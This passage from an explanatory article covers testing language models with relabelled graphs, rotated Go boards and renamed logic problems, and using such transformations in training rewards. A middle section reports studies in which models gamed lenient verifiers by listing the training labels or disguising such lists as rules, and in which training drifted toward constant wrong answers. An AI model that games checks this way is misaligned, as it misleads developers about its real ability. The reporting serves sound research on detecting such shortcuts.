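| Edge list | (A, B), (A, C), (B, C), (B, D), (C, D) |
| Adjacency list | A: B, C; B: A, C, D; C: A, B, D; D: B, C |
| Adjacency matrix | 0110, 1011, 1101, 0110 |

Shuffling the edges can add work, but relabelling the nodes does not if the program sorts the edges again afterwards. One of the researchers' sample problems has 19 nodes and 33 edges and asks for the shortest path from node 12 to node 19. With a shuffled edge list, a search that visits all nine nodes in that part of the graph has to go through the 33 edges nine times, which makes almost 300 edge checks in total.

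If accuracy falls after relabelling, the model was probably relying on the labels. If it falls after the edge list is shuffled, this may only mean that the task now takes more steps. An adjacency list helps separate these explanations because it keeps each node's neighbours together even when shuffled.

### Ten relabellings of every graph

Herbst and colleagues took their problems from Erdős, a published collection. They used 49 tasks, from counting edges to finding the shortest round trip, with 100 graphs for each. They tested six open models, all well behind the best current ones:

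- Qwen2.5, with 3 and 7 billion parameters.
- G1, which other researchers had made by fine-tuning these two Qwen models on Erdős problems, first on example solutions and then with reinforcement learning.
- OpenAI's gpt-oss, with 20 and 120 billion parameters and no special training on graphs.

The experiments took more than 1.5 million runs, all at temperature 0. On the original texts, Qwen-7B solved about 34% of the problems, G1-7B 69% and gpt-oss-120B 88%.

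For the relabelling test, the researchers gave each graph ten random sets of labels and sorted the edges each time. Accuracy fell noticeably on several easy tasks, mainly for G1 and gpt-oss. The relabelled versions also differed in edge order, because the original texts list the edges in the order a search from node 1 finds them. However, sorting the edges without relabelling the graph made little difference.

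The researchers also measured how much a model's answers varied. For tasks with a numerical answer, they divided the gap between the largest and smallest of the ten answers by the range of answers for that task. This spread is 0 for an invariant model. If the answers to a task range from 0 to 30 and a model's ten answers run from 4 to 7, the spread is 0.1.

G1's answers generally had a smaller spread than Qwen's. Herbst and colleagues attribute most of this to better accuracy, since a model that finds the right number all ten times has no spread. On some of the hardest tasks, though, fine-tuning reduced the spread with almost no gain in accuracy, which can also happen when a model repeats the same wrong number.

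Something like this may have happened with betweenness centrality, which measures how many shortest paths between other nodes run through a given node. Fine-tuning raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from about 3% to 39%. G1-7B still scored 36% with a shuffled edge list and 38% with an adjacency matrix, a format that sharply lowered its scores on many simpler tasks. A default answer of 0 would explain the stable score, because it requires no computation and is correct for any node that lies on no shortest path between two others.

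Changes on single tasks should be interpreted with some caution. G1's developers had published results at temperature 0.06, which is close to 0, and the overall averages agreed to within a percentage point, but Qwen's scores on individual tasks differed by up to 15 points.

### Consecutive numbers in the training data

The clearest case of dependence on labels involves bipartite graphs. Their nodes form two groups, such as workers and jobs, and every edge joins a node in one group to a node in the other. The task is to find a maximum matching, the largest set of edges in which no two share a node.

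In Erdős, the correct solution always put nodes 1 to some number x on one side and all higher-numbered nodes on the other. Herbst and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning taught G1 to use this pattern. Relabelling the nodes mixed the numbers, and accuracy on the task dropped.

A small constructed example shows how the pattern could help. The sides are 1, 2, 3 and 4, 5, 6, and the edge list is

(1, 4), (2, 5), (3, 5), (3, 6)

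Suppose a policy goes through the list and, for each new first number, takes the first pair whose second number is still free. It picks 1–4, 2–5 and 3–6, which is correct. It never has to work out which numbers are on which side, because every pair lists the same side first.

After one possible relabelling, the sorted list is

(1, 2), (2, 3), (3, 4), (5, 6)

The policy now picks all four pairs, although 1–2 and 2–3 share node 2. The correct answer is 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6. G1 may have learned a different shortcut, but any method that relies on consecutive numbers will have trouble here. Randomly relabelling every training instance, the repair described earlier for generators, would have removed the pattern.

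### Changing the edge order and the data structure

These are G1-7B's scores, in per cent, on four tasks in five versions. The labels are the original ones throughout.

| Task | Edge list, grouped by node | Edge list, shuffled | Adjacency list, nodes in order | Adjacency list, shuffled | Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List a node's neighbours | 98.5 | 84.7 | 96.5 | 96.2 | 39.0 |
| Find a maximal independent set | 77.8 | 44.1 | 75.9 | 67.6 | 13.0 |
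| Count the edges | 96.4 | 87.5 | 17.4 | 14.3 | 10.0 |
| Find a maximum matching | 78.4 | 7.9 | 45.8 | 7.9 | 10.0 |

(A maximal independent set is a set of nodes with no edges between them, to which no other node can be added.)

On the first two tasks, G1's scores drop roughly as expected from the extra work. Shuffling the edge list, which scatters each node's neighbours, lowers them by 14 and 34 points, while shuffling the adjacency list lowers them much less.

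Counting edges is different because an adjacency list records every edge twice, once at each end, so the model has to halve its count or skip the repeats. G1's score also fell to 16.7% when an edge list gave every edge in both directions, even though this was stated in the text. gpt-oss-120B still counted correctly on about 90% of the graphs with an adjacency list, so correcting for the repeats isn't hard in itself. G1 had apparently learned to count the pairs in one particular kind of list.

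The matching task is the most revealing. The shuffling did not change its labels, so nodes 1 to x are still all on one side, and a policy that used only this fact to find the two sides would still find them. But G1's score fell from 78.4% to 7.9%, so G1 must have depended on more than the node numbers.

One candidate is the position of a number within its pair. The shuffling also reverses some pairs, so (6, 9) may become (9, 6). In the constructed example, the shuffled list could be (5, 3), (1, 4), (6, 3), (2, 5). The policy would pick 5–3, 1–4 and 2–5, using node 5 twice.

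Extra work can't be the whole explanation for G1's fall, because its score was equally low with a shuffled adjacency list. The larger gpt-oss model makes a useful comparison. Its score on the same task fell from 95.6% to 69.7% when the researchers shuffled the edge list, but only from 95.5% to 92.6% when they shuffled the adjacency list. That is what one would expect of a model that solves the problem properly and sometimes fails when the search gets longer. (All the models also had a fixed limit on the length of their replies.)

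Qwen-7B, the model fine-tuned to make G1-7B, already solved more of the matching problems when the edges were sorted (14%) than when they were shuffled (0.8%). Fine-tuning therefore seems to have strengthened an existing dependence on edge order.

### Changing the syntax

Herbst and colleagues also wrote the same edge lists in four formats: the original Erdős sentences, JSON, NetworkX and PyG. For each task, they calculated the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the formats, then averaged these deviations over the tasks.

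| Model | Smaller version | Larger version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 5.98 points | 5.86 points |
| G1 | 9.69 points | 10.51 points |
| gpt-oss | 5.41 points | 3.45 points |

On 28 of the 49 tasks, G1-7B did best with the Erdős format, which was in its training data. Qwen-7B did best with JSON on 24 of them. The format made little difference for gpt-oss-120B, which averaged 88% in every format except PyG.

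Much of G1's variation came from PyG, which changes more than the notation. PyG code lists the starting nodes of all the edges in one row and their end nodes in another. The edges 1–7, 1–12 and 1–6, each in both directions, become

1, 7, 1, 12, 1, 6

7, 1, 12, 1, 6, 1

To find the neighbours of node 1, the model has to find each 1 in the top row and count to the same position in the bottom row. With 33 edges, each row has 66 entries. Herbst and colleagues suggest that this search explains the poor results. If so, the figures for G1 partly measure added difficulty, as the figures for a shuffled edge list do.

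The researchers conclude that fine-tuning reduces sensitivity to labels but can increase sensitivity to structure and format. The figures support this in percentage points, but G1's accuracy was also much higher. As a share of accuracy on the original texts, the standard deviation was about 15% for G1-7B, 17% for Qwen-7B and 4% for gpt-oss-120B. By this measure, fine-tuning did not make the model more sensitive to format, though it didn't make it robust either.

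G1 was trained on graphs written in only one way. In *GRAIN*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the same graphs under varied node names and narratives, and rewarded it for recovering the graph's structure.

### Recognising a relabelled graph

The experiments described so far gave the model one version of a graph at a time. In *Detecting Differences Is Not Understanding Structure*, Thushalika, Kishanthan and Hevapathige (2026) put two graphs in the same prompt and asked whether they were isomorphic, meaning that relabelling one would give the other. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B at temperature 0, without asking for written reasoning.

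Half of the 800 pairs consisted of two non-isomorphic graphs with 8 to 15 nodes each. In 300 of these pairs, the graphs differed in the number of nodes, the number of edges or both. In the other 100, they had the same number of nodes and edges and the same list of degrees (the number of edges at each node). The remaining 400 pairs each consisted of a random graph with 5, 10, 15 or 20 nodes and a relabelled copy of it, so the correct answer was always "isomorphic".

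The models received either a short question or detailed instructions that defined isomorphism and stated that node names are arbitrary. The table gives the share of correct answers when graphs were given as edge lists. The last two rows are simple policies added for comparison.

| Model or policy | Prompt | Different graphs | Relabelled copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Short | 100.0% | 0.0% |
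| GPT-4o-mini | Detailed | 99.8% | 11.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Short | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Detailed | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Short | 98.8% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Detailed | 99.0% | 31.5% |
| Always answer "different" | – | 100% | 0% |
| Compare nodes, edges and degrees | – | 75% | 100% |

Across all prompts and three data formats, the models were right on 91.5–100% of the different graphs and 0–39.2% of the copies. They were also right on 88–100% of the different graphs with equal degrees. The high scores on different graphs, even on pairs with equal degrees, don't by themselves show skill, because a policy that always answers "different" would get all of these pairs right and all of the copies wrong. Gemini's results almost exactly match this policy's.

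Averaging the two columns removes the advantage of always giving the same answer, which scores 50%. The models averaged between 49.8% and 68.7%. Comparing nodes, edges and degrees, as the detailed prompt suggested, would score 87.5%, even though it fails on all 100 pairs with equal degrees.

An ordinary relabelling check would not have revealed the bias, because always giving the same answer passes every invariance check. The experiment revealed it because the researchers knew the right answer for every pair and included pairs of both kinds.

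The results don't show how much the relabelling itself contributed to the failures. Thushalika and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test pairs of identical texts. If a model also called those "different", its preference for that answer would be enough to explain the failures. If it recognised identical texts but not relabelled copies, the new labels would be the cause. Difficulty also matters, because a single mismatch proves that two graphs differ, while proving that they match requires finding a partner for every node, which is hard for a model that answers immediately.

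Llama's best result does show some ability to distinguish the two kinds of pair. With the detailed prompt and one of the other formats, it answered "isomorphic" for 39.2% of the copies and only 1.8% of the different graphs. This gap may come from the easiest cases, since a quarter of the copies had just five nodes, fewer than any of the different graphs. The researchers did not report results by size.

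### Rotating a Go board

Board games also have symmetries. In Go, two players place black and white stones on a grid, usually of 19 by 19 points, and capture stones by surrounding them. In a life-and-death problem, the solver must find the move that saves or kills a group of stones in a local fight. The rules are the same in every direction, so rotating or reflecting the board moves the solution in the same way. Swapping the colours and the player to move leaves the solution on the same point.

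In *TsuGO*, Bai, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a collection of such problems mainly to study how language models search for a solution, but they also ran a small test of these symmetries. They first checked on 300 problems that the transformations produced valid positions with the right answers. The models then chose one of four moves, at temperature 0 and without showing any reasoning. To compare answers, the researchers mapped each new choice back to the original board. After a half turn, for example, P15 becomes E5, so a model that first chose P15 should now choose E5.

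| Version | Correct | Same choice as on the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.7% | – |
| Half turn | 40.0% | 60.0% |
| Mirror image | 31.1% | 64.4% |
| Colours swapped | 28.9% | 77.8% |

The sample has only ten problems per model. The percentages fit a total of 90 answers, which would mean nine models, as in the main experiment. If so, correct answers rose from 24 (26.7%) to 36 (40.0%) after a half turn. A half turn can't make a Go problem easier, so chance probably explains much of the rise.

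Random guessing among four moves would be right 25% of the time, so the models did little better than chance on the original problems. The last column therefore mostly compares wrong answers. Independent guesses would agree only 25% of the time, so the models' answers to different versions were related, but not necessarily because the models understood the position. If the four moves kept their letters, a model that always chose B would give the same answer every time. Shuffling the options as well would rule out this explanation.

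The higher agreement after a colour swap is also weak evidence that colours matter less to the models than directions. The correct point doesn't move, so a model that chose points by coordinates and ignored the stones would pass. A better test would use problems the models can solve. In the main experiment, where models could reason first, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right move in 80% of the easy four-option problems, while the other eight models chose it in 31% to 52%.

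## Equivalent instances in the training reward

The experiments on logic problems, graphs and Go boards used equivalent instances to test finished models. A developer can also use them during training, either by adding rewritten copies of the training problems or by having the verifier check answers on more than one version of each problem. This can remove shortcuts that an ordinary verifier rewards, but some ways of doing it reward a model for being consistently wrong.

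### Asking again, or running one answer twice

Most of the model tests described so far ask again. The model answers both the source and the follow-up, and the tester compares the two answers. The alternative is to ask once and run that one answer on both instances:

```
ask again:  y1 = policy(x);  y2 = policy(g(x))
            report a violation unless y2 = φ(y1)

run twice:  y = policy(x)
            report a violation unless verify(x, y) = verify(g(x), y)
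```

Running an answer twice only makes sense if the answer applies to other instances. The number 8 may be the length of the shortest path in one graph, but that doesn't tell us the length in another. A program that finds shortest paths can run on any graph, and a rule that sorts objects into two classes can run on any set of such objects. Running the same answer twice requires only one reply from the model, so random variation between replies can't cause a violation.

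Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, introduced a check of this kind, which they call Isomorphic Perturbation Testing. Their problems come from SLR-Bench, a generated benchmark presented by Helff, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *SLR*. Each problem describes some trains and their cars, labels every train as eastbound or westbound, and asks for a rule that separates the two groups. The facts and the rule are in Prolog, a programming language for logic. A very small problem looks like this:

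```
has_car(train0, car0).  car_color(car0, red).   eastbound(train0).
has_car(train1, car1).  car_color(car1, blue).  westbound(train1).
```

Here are two possible answers:

```
eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red).

eastbound(train0).  westbound(train1).
```

The upper answer is the rule that a train T is eastbound if it has a car C and C is red. The lower answer just repeats the labels. Comparing answers with a stored rule would be too strict, because the same rule can be written with its conditions in another order or with other variable names. Verifiers for such tasks therefore often run the answer on the given trains and check whether it produces the correct labels. This check, which Helff and colleagues call extensional verification, accepts both answers.

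The isomorphic verifier also renames the trains and cars (train0 becomes t1, car0 becomes c1), leaves colours and other attributes unchanged, and runs the same answer on the renamed problem. The rule still works because t1 has a red car, but the list fails because it refers to train0, which no longer exists, and doesn't include t1. An answer that passes on the original problem and fails on the renamed one counts as a shortcut.

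This works only because the verifier leaves the answer unchanged. The verifier check in an earlier section renamed the submitted answer together with the instance. That would turn the list into "eastbound(t1), westbound(t2)", which passes again. The choice between the two checks depends on whether a correct answer may contain names. In SLR-Bench it may not, since the prompt asks for a rule of the form `eastbound(Train) :- Body.`

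A verifier could reject plain lists by their form alone, but a check on form would miss a rule that GPT-5 once gave, under which a train is eastbound if it contains any car on a list running from car0_1 to car10_1. That rule has the required form even though it is still a list. Renaming the objects exposes both kinds of list.

It would not expose a rule that describes every eastbound train separately by the colours and lengths of its cars, such as "a red short car followed by a blue long one, or a green car followed by ...". Those attributes keep their names, so the rule passes both times although it generalises no better than a list. The prompt asks for the shortest correct rule, but neither verifier checks the rule's length.

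### Shortcuts by model and difficulty

SLR-Bench has 20 levels in four tiers. Helff and colleagues gave each model 250 problems per tier. The table shows the number of shortcuts, and its last column shows the share of hard problems that the model solved with a rule that still worked after the renaming.

| Model | Basic | Easy | Medium | Hard | Hard problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
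| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 0 | 1 | 23 | 59 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 0 | 0 | 14 | 18 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0 | 37 | 147 | 184 | 3% |
| Olmo-3.1 32B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 2% |
| Olmo-3 32B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| Olmo-3 7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Eight other models produced no shortcuts: three sizes of Ministral 3, the chat version of GPT-5, and four older OpenAI models from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4.5.

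GPT-5 nano accounts for 368 of the 500 shortcuts (74%). On the hard problems, it would have scored about 77% under an extensional verifier, compared with about 50% for GPT-5. The leaderboard that Helff and colleagues published with the benchmark gives nano only 2% on these problems. The token count and cost match, so both scores apparently come from the same run, and whatever judge produced the leaderboard already rejected the lists.

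Shortcuts were much more common on difficult problems, with 459 of the 500 in the upper two tiers, partly because models leave more of those problems unsolved. Of the problems that GPT-5 nano failed to solve properly, it used a shortcut on roughly 57% of the easy ones, 67% of the medium ones and 76% of the hard ones. This rate rises with difficulty, but much less steeply than the number of cases, which goes from 37 to 184.

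Shortcuts also increased with reasoning effort. GPT-5 mini used none at low effort and 83 at high effort. It also solved about 250 more problems properly at high effort, so most of its additional successes were real solutions.

Helff and colleagues find the disguised lists especially worrying and read them as a sign that training may reward a model for hiding its shortcuts. That can't be ruled out, but a more ordinary explanation is that the prompt requires a rule, so a model that has found no pattern would write such a list to follow the format.

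The prompt requires a rule, so a model that found no pattern but tried to follow the format would write the same thing.

### Does RLVR cause the shortcuts?

Helff and colleagues conclude that these shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR, but the comparison between models is weak evidence for this. Two Olmo-3 models trained with RLVR produced no shortcuts, and GPT-5 mini produced 83 at high effort but none at low effort. The results table also marks the training method of the OpenAI models as presumed.

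The label on the Ministral models is also doubtful. Helff and colleagues describe them as reasoning models without RLVR, but according to *Ministral 3* (2026), the reasoning versions were trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics and code problems, and only the instruction-following versions were not. Either the tested models were not reasoning models, or they are three more RLVR models without shortcuts. About half of their answers were not valid rules.

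The closest comparison is between the two 32B Olmo models, because Olmo-3.1 had the same kind of training as Olmo-3 but more of it. Olmo-3.1 produced 13 shortcuts in 1,000 problems, while Olmo-3 produced none, a difference too large to be chance. But Olmo-3.1 was also less accurate on the basic problems (81% versus 99%), so the extra training had changed more than its use of shortcuts.

The training experiment is much better evidence. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7B Olmo-3 model on SLR-Bench for about 500 steps. The only difference was the verifier that computed the reward (maximum 10 points). They scored both runs with both verifiers throughout.

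With the extensional verifier, the two scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the extensional score kept rising while the isomorphic score levelled off, and by step 500 the gap between them had reached about 3.5 points. The model was earning more reward without getting better at finding rules. With the isomorphic verifier, the gap stayed close to zero.

So training with a lenient verifier can produce this behaviour in a model of this size, and renaming the trains removes the incentive. The experiment doesn't show how GPT-5 nano learned to write lists, since outsiders don't know which verifiers OpenAI used in training. It had one run per verifier and covered one kind of problem, and Helff and colleagues acknowledge that results might differ for mathematical or causal reasoning.

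Training with a verifier that accepts some wrong answers doesn't always make a model more likely to give them. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) used GRPO to train a tiny network on 64 single-digit multiplications. GRPO is a common RLVR algorithm that samples several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The verifier accepted the right product and exactly one wrong answer per problem, and the researchers varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer. Before training, about 13% of the accepted answers were wrong. This share fell by 10 percentage points when every problem had a different accepted wrong answer, and rose by 66 points when all 64 had the same one.

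The explanation is that all the problems train the same network. Each problem that accepts a wrong answer makes it more likely everywhere, and each problem that rejects it makes it less likely everywhere. In a simplified version of their analysis, an accepted error gains on the right answer roughly when

share of problems that accept it > share of all answers that the verifier accepts

The outcome also depended on the optimiser and the step size, and with some settings even the shared error hardly grew. But in every setting where training converged, errors accepted on many problems ended up more common than errors accepted on few.

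Listing the trains passes extensional verification on every problem in SLR-Bench, so it resembles the error that was accepted on all 64 multiplications. The comparison is loose, because the multiplication error was the same string each time, while the lists differ from problem to problem. If it holds, developers should first fix the errors a model can repeat on every problem. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of accepted errors. At one step size, the network's true accuracy was 8 points higher after removing the shared error than after removing the scattered ones, and at another it was 38 points higher.

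The problem isn't visible in the reward curve alone. Suppose the verifier accepts 60% of answers at first and 80% later, while lists grow from 10% to 50% of the accepted answers. The reward has risen by a third, but correct answers have fallen from 54% to 40% of all answers. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that no program can detect this from the training record alone, however complete, because an accepted answer looks the same in the record whether it is right or wrong. Detecting it requires outside information, such as a person's check of some accepted answers. The renaming check also provides some, because it requires a correct rule to still hold when the names change.

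### Training on rewritten questions

Another approach varies the questions rather than the verifier. *Your Language Model May Think Too Rigidly* (Yao, Cen and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "description symmetry" for questions that state the same problem in different ways. The paper uses supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given solutions, without a reward.

Their program splits a question into lines, shuffles the lines, inserts premises about unconnected quantities, and keeps the original answer. The arithmetic questions define each quantity from at most two others, for example "A is 3, B is 4, C is A plus B". The original questions give these lines in the order in which a solver needs them. These are the average scores, in per cent, of Llama-3.2-3B after different kinds of training:

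| Method | Lines in solving order | Random order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 77.6 | 43.8 | 37.8 |
| Original questions, solution steps reordered | 79.6 | 44.1 | 32.9 |
| Original questions, then a vote over eight paraphrases | 64.6 | 62.6 | 62.6 |
| Shuffled questions with extra premises | 80.8 | 80.0 | 80.8 |

Training on shuffled questions almost removed the effect of order, without lowering the score on the original order. Training on reordered solutions did not do this, so the questions themselves have to vary. The gain extended to questions one step harder than any in the training data. When these were presented in random order, the model trained on shuffled questions solved 37.5% of them, while the model trained on original questions solved none.

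On a second benchmark, iGSM, the model trained on original questions already scored between 71% and 73% in all three orders, and the new training added 11 to 12 points in each. Since that model was already hardly sensitive to order, the gain probably comes instead from the larger number of training examples or from practice in ignoring irrelevant premises.

### GRAIN and the names of nodes

Yuan and colleagues, whose work on varied node names came up in the section on graphs, first measured how much the names matter. They gave several models shortest-path problems under four naming schemes: standard labels such as 0 and 1, random large numbers, meaningful names such as places, and a mixture that includes garbled strings and aliases. These are some of the scores, in per cent, for problems in plain graph language:

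| Model | Standard | Random numbers | Meaningful | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 3.2, reasoning | 96.6 | 91.5 | 93.2 | 96.7 |
| GPT-5 nano | 83.3 | 66.7 | 75.0 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.0 | 40.0 | 51.7 | 51.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 23.3 | 13.3 | 51.7 | 40.0 |

Most of the percentages are consistent with samples of about 60 questions, so differences of 10 or even 15 points could be chance. Gemini's jump from 13.3% to 51.7% is too large to be chance. GPT-5 nano's pattern changed when the same kind of problem was presented as a story, such as one about deliveries. It then scored best with random numbers, at 76.7%. Besides relabelling the nodes, the mixed scheme requires the reader to work out which aliases belong to the same node.

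To make a model less sensitive to names, Yuan and colleagues split the work. Their system, GRAIN, reads the problem, writes down the graph in a fixed format, and calls an ordinary program to solve it. The language model therefore mainly has to copy the graph correctly. Its reward for a well-formed reply is

R = answer score + |E ∩ Ê| / |E ∪ Ê|

where E is the set of true edges with their lengths and Ê is the set the model wrote down. The fraction is 1 for a perfect copy. In the four-node graph from earlier sections, a model that copies four edges correctly but gives C–D a length of 3 instead of 8 has four edges in common with the truth, out of six different edges in the two sets together, and scores 0.67. A malformed reply gets a penalty instead.

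The fraction, which Yuan and colleagues call a structure invariance reward, compares each copy with the true graph and never compares versions of a problem with each other. The invariance comes from the training data, where every graph appears in eight versions, with four naming schemes each written both in plain graph language and as a story. All eight have the same true edges, so a model earns the full reward every time only if it can recover those edges regardless of the names and the story. Because the reward is based on the true graph, a model gains nothing by making the same mistake in all eight versions.

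Supervised fine-tuning on problems of the same kind first brought the model, Qwen3-4B, to 89.1% on six graph tasks. Reinforcement learning then raised this to 95.8%. Most of the gain came from two tasks, breadth-first search (from 82.5% to 98.3%) and finding central nodes (from 74.2% to 92.7%). The model was already above 99% on shortest paths. Breadth-first search breaks ties by the order of the names, so a solver has to recompute the correct answer for each naming scheme.

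When the varied names were removed from the method, accuracy fell from 96.8% to 79.2%, and the typical spread between naming schemes rose from about 0.7 to 5.8 points. Without the structure reward, accuracy fell to 84.7%, and the share of graphs copied without any error fell from 97.3% to 63.1%. Supervised fine-tuning alone had reached 90.2% on that measure, so rewarding only the final answer seems to have made the model copy graphs less accurately. The gap between 84.7% and 63.1% suggests that the model reached the right answer from a wrong graph on about a fifth of the questions. This can happen when, for instance, the graph is missing an edge far from the shortest path.

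### Rewarding agreement alone

GRAIN's reward requires the true graph. A developer without reference answers can instead reward a model for giving consistent answers to two versions of a question. Uscidda, Tintore Gazulla and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Interrogation*, did this for questions about pictures, such as whether object A is to the left of object B. Mirroring the picture flips the correct answer, and cropping it without losing either object leaves the answer unchanged. The reward is 1 if the two answers are related as the answer map requires, and 0 otherwise.

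GRPO needs a score for every sampled answer, but this reward scores pairs. Uscidda and colleagues sample K answers to each version and pair them so that as few pairs as possible are consistent. Suppose the answers to the original are True, True, True, False, and those to the mirrored picture are False, False, True, False. This pairing matches True with True and False with False once each, which gives two inconsistent pairs and leaves two consistent ones. A model that guesses at random would average a reward of 0.5 with random pairing, but about 1/√(πK) with this pairing, or 0.14 when K is 16.

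On questions about left and right, depth, size and distance, training on consistency alone worked nearly as well as training on the true answers. To see how this can happen, suppose a model answers each version of a yes-or-no question correctly with probability p, and its answers are paired at random. A right answer earns the reward if its partner is also right, which has probability p, while a wrong answer earns it with probability 1 − p. Training therefore strengthens whichever answer the model already gives more often.

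For example, suppose a model is right 70% of the time on 80 questions and 30% of the time on another 20. Its average accuracy is 62%. If training makes the model always give the answer it already gives most often to each question, accuracy rises to 80% and the reward reaches its maximum. But the model now gets the other 20 questions wrong every time, and further training on agreement cannot correct them. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves the same result for a related reward, given for agreeing with the majority of the model's own answers to one question.

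The strict pairing prevents rewards for lucky guesses, but it doesn't help with a model that always confuses left with right. Such a model passes the mirror test every time because its error commutes with the answer map, as explained earlier.

Training can also lead a model to replace correct answers with wrong ones. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a run in which Qwen2.5-3B learned science problems from majority votes. By step 846, it was answering 0 to unrelated problems. In one of them, it correctly worked out 68.4 grams of sugar but gave 0 as its final answer. It received the full reward because all its sampled answers agreed.

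Ding (2026) reports in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* that this kind of collapse appears only when training uses many problems. The problems share the model's parameters, so a small shift towards one answer spreads from problem to problem while the model is still unsure. In a small network, Ding prevented the collapse by removing the direction of change shared by the problems, and brought it back by restoring that direction. Models that were confident from the start didn't collapse in Ding's simulations. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), the general question of when training without reference answers works is unsettled.

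A model that answers 0 to every question agrees with itself across rephrasings, so rewarding that agreement does not protect against a constant answer. *Co-rewarding* (2025) rewards agreement by using the majority answer to a rephrased question as the label for the original, and vice versa. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) also proposes rewarding similar outputs across paraphrases, with an optional term for accuracy.

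A transformation that changes the answer can work better, if the developer picks the right one. In the shortest-path problem, a model that always answers 0 would fail the check if the developer added 10 to the edges at the destination, but it would pass if the developer tripled the weights, because three times 0 is still 0. Developers of generated puzzles can usually avoid this problem by using their solver to find a reference answer for each version and rewarding correctness on both.

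### Holding back some transformations

Once a transformation has been used in training, passing a test with it is weaker evidence that the model follows the structure of a problem. The model may have learned to handle only that kind of rewriting. New random seeds don't change this, because a model trained on thousands of relabelled graphs just gets another one. To test whether the model follows the structure, the tester needs a family of transformations that training never used.

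Yuan and colleagues kept 24 story settings and some naming styles out of training. GRAIN's accuracy was 88.0% on problems that used these, compared with 95.8% on problems with familiar stories and names. The model with supervised fine-tuning alone fell from 89.1% to 73.3%. GRAIN was still clearly better, but a test with only familiar stories and names would have missed its loss of almost eight points. The split tests only renaming and retelling, and because both changed at once, it doesn't show which caused the loss.

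Yao and colleagues trained with at most four irrelevant premises per question and tested with up to 40, so the test used a harder version of the same edit. They left paraphrases for future work. Paraphrases would have been a more independent test, since neither shuffling lines nor adding premises teaches a model to recognise new wording.

G1, the graph model discussed earlier, shows why the choice of family matters. Fine-tuning made it less sensitive to labels but left it heavily dependent on the order of the edges. For shortest paths, a developer might train on relabelled graphs and shuffled edge lists, and keep three other edits for testing: splitting an edge with a new node, adding a constant to the edges at the destination, and adding an edge that creates a shorter route. The last edit checks whether the model has learned to ignore changes that should affect its answer, as Dong and Qin's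 networks did after training on harmless attachments.

The same applies to the train problems. Training with the isomorphic verifier discourages the model from using names, so the near-zero gap in that run can't show whether the model found another shortcut, such as describing each train by its cars. One way to check is to generate new trains from each problem's hidden rule and run the model's answer on them. This check should stay out of the reward, because the few trains in a problem often fit several rules. In the two-train example, "has no blue car" is as good an answer as "has a red car", but it would fail on a new train with one red and one blue car.

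Developers also have to avoid using a held-back family to make decisions during development. If they train ten models and keep the one that scores best on split edges, that score is partly luck, and the next test needs a family that wasn't used to choose the model.
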